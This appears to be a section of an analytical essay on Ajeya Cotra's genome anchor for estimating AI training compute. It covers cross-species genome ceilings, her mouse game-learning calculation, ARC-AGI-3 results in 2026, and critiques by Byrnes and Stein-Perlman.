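If genome size gives only a ceiling on inherited information, comparisons between species can still be useful. When several species share an ability, the inherited part of that ability has to fit in each of their genomes, so the smallest genome sets the tightest ceiling. This is an inference from what a ceiling is, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the species really do share the ability.

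Honeybees can learn a matching rule, so a 60-megabyte genome is enough to pass on that capacity. Monkeys have twelve times as much DNA and can learn it too, but that doesn't raise the figure. For abilities that crows share with apes, the upper limit on the genetic information needed falls from about 750 megabytes to about 340, if a crow's genome is near the average size for birds. A large genome such as the lungfish's would affect the limit for an ability only if no animal with a smaller genome had that ability.

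This argument can go wrong in two ways. A bee and a monkey may pass the same test by different means, in which case the size of the bee's genome puts a ceiling only on the genetic information needed for the bee's method. The ceilings for separate abilities also can't be combined into one for all of them. Sixty megabytes are enough for matching in a bee and 340 for what a crow does, but no animal shows that 340 megabytes would be enough for one brain with all the abilities of both.

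Humans are the only living species with human-level ability, so the smallest genome known to support it is the human one. Neanderthals would not lower the ceiling even if their abilities were the same as ours, because they inherited a genome of practically the same length from the same ancestors. Chimpanzees have the same limitation as evidence about nearly human ability. A second, independent case might have lowered the ceiling a great deal. If birds had also evolved human-level ability, the ceiling would be perhaps 340 megabytes. If only salamanders had evolved it, the ceiling would be at least 3.5 gigabytes, although the instructions for the mind itself might have been no longer. The 750-megabyte ceiling therefore depends partly on which lineage happened to evolve human-level ability.

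The share of the human genome under evolutionary constraint suggests a much lower figure, and using it does not require comparing humans with a second intelligent species. However, it does not show how much of the constrained DNA is for the brain.

### Cotra's mouse calculation

Cotra tried the anchor on a problem small enough that she could check the estimate against what researchers had already achieved. She asked how much computation it would take to train a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. This training would be a form of meta-learning, in which the model learns how to learn. A person needs a few hours to get good at a new game, and she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds.

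For the model's size she looked at animals. Mice can learn complex new behaviours, and the evidence for smaller animals seemed to her more ambiguous. She estimated that a mouse brain performs about 10¹² FLOP per second and assumed that a model with a tenth of that, 10¹¹, would do. An ordinary network of that speed would have about 3 × 10⁹ parameters. Using the scaling rule from her work on existing systems, in which K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, she got

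3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

(Her text gives the parameter count as 10¹¹, which would make the total about 4 × 10²⁶, but her total matches a count of 3 × 10⁹.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, the training would cost $200 million. She thought it unsurprising that nobody had spent that much on learning to play games.

The genome anchor gives a much lower price. A mouse has almost as much DNA as a human, so Cotra assigned the mouse 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters as well. With one hour-long data point for each,

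3,600 × 10¹¹ × (7.5 × 10⁸) = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra put the cost at $2.25 million, though her price per FLOP gives $2.7 million. Either figure is only two or three times what AlphaStar cost, and a company could easily have paid it. Yet no model in 2020 could learn complex new skills over several subjective minutes, despite various attempts. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but Cotra thought these were tasks a person would already know how to do from the description. She took the lack of such a model as "substantial evidence" against the anchor.

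The evidence is weaker than it looks from the two prices, because she changed both the parameter count and the data requirement between them. The parameter count fell fourfold, from 3 × 10⁹ to 7.5 × 10⁸, and the data requirement fell from about 22 data points per parameter to one. If the genome version used the same scaling rule as the ordinary network, it would take about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $77 million, a third of the ordinary network's price. With 2.5 data points per parameter, as her median for humans implies, it would cost about $7 million. The anchor was already doubtful by 2020 if the true figure was near $2 million or $7 million, but not obviously if it was $77 million.

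Genome size also contributes little when the anchor compares species. The anchor's human figure of 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP is more than four billion times the mouse figure. The model's speed accounts for a factor of 100,000, the horizon for a factor of about 44,000, and the parameter count for a factor of 1. If the anchor is right, a human model takes more compute to train than a mouse-like one only because of speed and horizon, neither of which is based on DNA.

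For small brains, the genome anchor gives more parameters than an ordinary network would have. The nematode's genome corresponds to 25 million parameters, while its nervous system has about 7,000 synapses. By Cotra's ratio of speed to parameters, an ordinary network running at less than about a fortieth of a mouse brain's speed has fewer parameters than a mouse genome has bytes. The anchor can therefore reduce the parameter count only for animals with fairly large brains, and the reduction is enormous for humans because the human brain is so large.

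By the smallest-genome argument, the mouse may be the wrong animal to use. If honeybees show enough flexible learning to qualify, the relevant genome has 60 million bytes, and the same calculation gives about 2 × 10²² FLOP, costing roughly $220,000. That would make the failure to find such models in 2020 harder to explain. But Cotra assumed that the task needs a brain larger than a bee's, and if so, the bee's genome doesn't show what the task requires.

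### Learning new games since 2020

Researchers now have a test close to the one Cotra had in mind. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so players must explore, work out the goal and then plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.37 per cent.

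The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. For each level it is

(human actions / model actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1 per cent on that level. The organisers planned to stop a model after five times the human number, and at that limit a completed level still earns 4 per cent. A total under 1 per cent therefore suggests that the models were failing to finish most levels, not just finishing them slowly.

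Six months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can carry forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the more detailed figures call for some caution. Even the lower score is far beyond anything Cotra could cite in 2020.

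This means Cotra can no longer rely on models being unable to learn new games quickly. It doesn't confirm the genome anchor, which predicted that the ability would take little compute. A model of about 750 million parameters that learned new games after 3 × 10²³ FLOP of suitable training would be good evidence for the anchor. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nine times the mouse figure. Success by a much larger system trained with much more compute is consistent with every one of Cotra's hypotheses that allows for the ability by 2026.

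The low scores of March 2026 don't refute the anchor either, because nobody seems to have run the experiment that the mouse calculation describes. That experiment requires 750 million data points of an hour each, or about 86,000 years of play across many different games. AlphaStar had more total experience than that in 2019, about 400,000 subjective years, but all of it was in StarCraft, which teaches a model to play StarCraft, not to learn games.

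Too little is known about Astra to use it to decide between the two readings of the genome anchor. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that scientists do not yet know much about how the system works, and denies that success on the test proves general intelligence. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra with either reading without knowing its parameter count and the mix of short and long tasks in its training.

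### What a genome corresponds to in machine learning

A model's parameters stay fixed while it plays a game, so what it learns during play is in its notes and the reasoning it retains. Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the harness let it keep more of its earlier reasoning, and ARC Prize found that it wrote down game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. These notes and the retained reasoning must be tiny compared with the parameters.

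If the genome stands for the parameters, the brain has the opposite proportions. The genome is small and fixed, while the synapses, which change during life, hold something like a million times more information. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, has objected to the anchor partly for this reason and proposed a different set of correspondences. Humans learn during their lives, so the complexity of an adult's thinking is not limited to what the genome contains.

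| In biology | In the genome anchor | In Byrnes's version |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | The model's parameters | The architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings |
| The synapses of an adult | What the model stores while it runs | The model's parameters |
| One human life | One long training episode | One complete training run |
| Many generations | One complete training run | Repeated runs to improve the settings |

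In his version, the genome corresponds to the code that defines and trains a network, along with choices such as the network's size and how far each update moves the parameters. Excluding general-purpose libraries, that code is usually well under a megabyte, so a ceiling of 750 megabytes does not constrain it. Replacing the human genome with a lungfish's would not change the computation needed for training.

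The amount of computation would instead depend on how many full training runs researchers need before the settings are right. Byrnes guessed 10 to 100 but said he had no particular basis for the number. He pointed out that developers of the largest models work out good settings from smaller experiments. As far as he knew, OpenAI had trained its largest GPT-3 model only once. Someone replied that 10 to 100 runs would need only 10 to 100 times the computation of Cotra's lifetime anchor. Her adjusted median for that anchor is 10²⁸ FLOP, so the total would be 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP, at least 3,000 times less than the genome anchor's median. The same person estimated that, with Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, transformative AI would then have a 50% chance of arriving by about 2035.

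Another reply was that adding the computation for a lifetime's learning barely changes the genome anchor, because 10²⁸ is negligible beside 3 × 10³³. The arithmetic is correct, but it addresses the amount of computation, whereas Byrnes objected that the genome is being matched with the wrong thing. Cotra's preferred reading partly answers his objection, because in it the parameters do correspond to synapses.

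Byrnes thought the truth lay between the two columns, though much closer to his own. The genomic bottleneck methods fit this middle position. Shuvaev's small network output a single strength for each connection, but *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also describes a stochastic form, which specifies a range of likely strengths and samples from it. A genome that worked this way would give each brain a rough starting point, which experience would then adjust. The genome's length would include compressed parameters and learning rules in unknown proportions, plus junk.

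One critic argued that the genome may be only half of the encoding, since a dinosaur's DNA would be of little use without the right egg or womb. The critic then reconsidered, because a single kind of womb can produce all the variation in a species, which suggests that most of the information is in the DNA. Byrnes thought this proved little, since the womb could contribute a lot of information that is the same for everyone. But he could not see how a womb would convey which brain regions connect to which, and he noted that some very premature babies develop normally without the last 10 to 15 weeks of gestation. If he is right, accounting for the womb raises the ceiling set by the genome only slightly.

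### Short recipes can be hard to find

In *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that the size of the human genome is an upper limit on the complexity of the human learning algorithm, but he rejects the genome anchor. He reasons from this limit that training a human-level model takes at most the effort of finding an algorithm no more complex than the genome, plus the comparatively small effort of a lifetime of learning. But he adds that we learn "almost nothing" about how hard a simple algorithm is to find from knowing that it exists. Cotra's use of the genome as a parameter count, he writes, "makes no sense to me".

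A short string can be harder to find than a much longer one. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but guessing it takes about 10³⁸ attempts on average. GPT-3's parameters take up billions of times more space, yet OpenAI found good values for them in a single training run. This was possible because training shows at every step which way to move each parameter, whereas a wrong key gives no clue about the right one. Cotra can infer how much computation it takes to find a genome-like model from the model's length only if the search gives feedback as training does.

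Cotra acknowledged that this assumption might fail, and it is a large one. According to Epoch AI, the genome anchor differs from the evolution anchor in assuming that researchers can search far more efficiently than natural selection by using gradients, which are calculations that show how to adjust each parameter. Cotra's median estimates are 3 × 10³³ FLOP for the genome anchor and 10⁴¹ FLOP for the evolution anchor, so the more efficient search has to reduce the computation by a factor of about 30 million. Replacing a pufferfish's genome with a lungfish's changes the genome anchor's estimate only 230-fold.

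No published reply to Stein-Perlman seems to address this. A defender of the anchor could cite the small "genomes" that Shuvaev's team found with gradients. But the anchor requires such a search to work for a genome of 750 million parameters, which expands into a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and gets feedback once every five subjective years.
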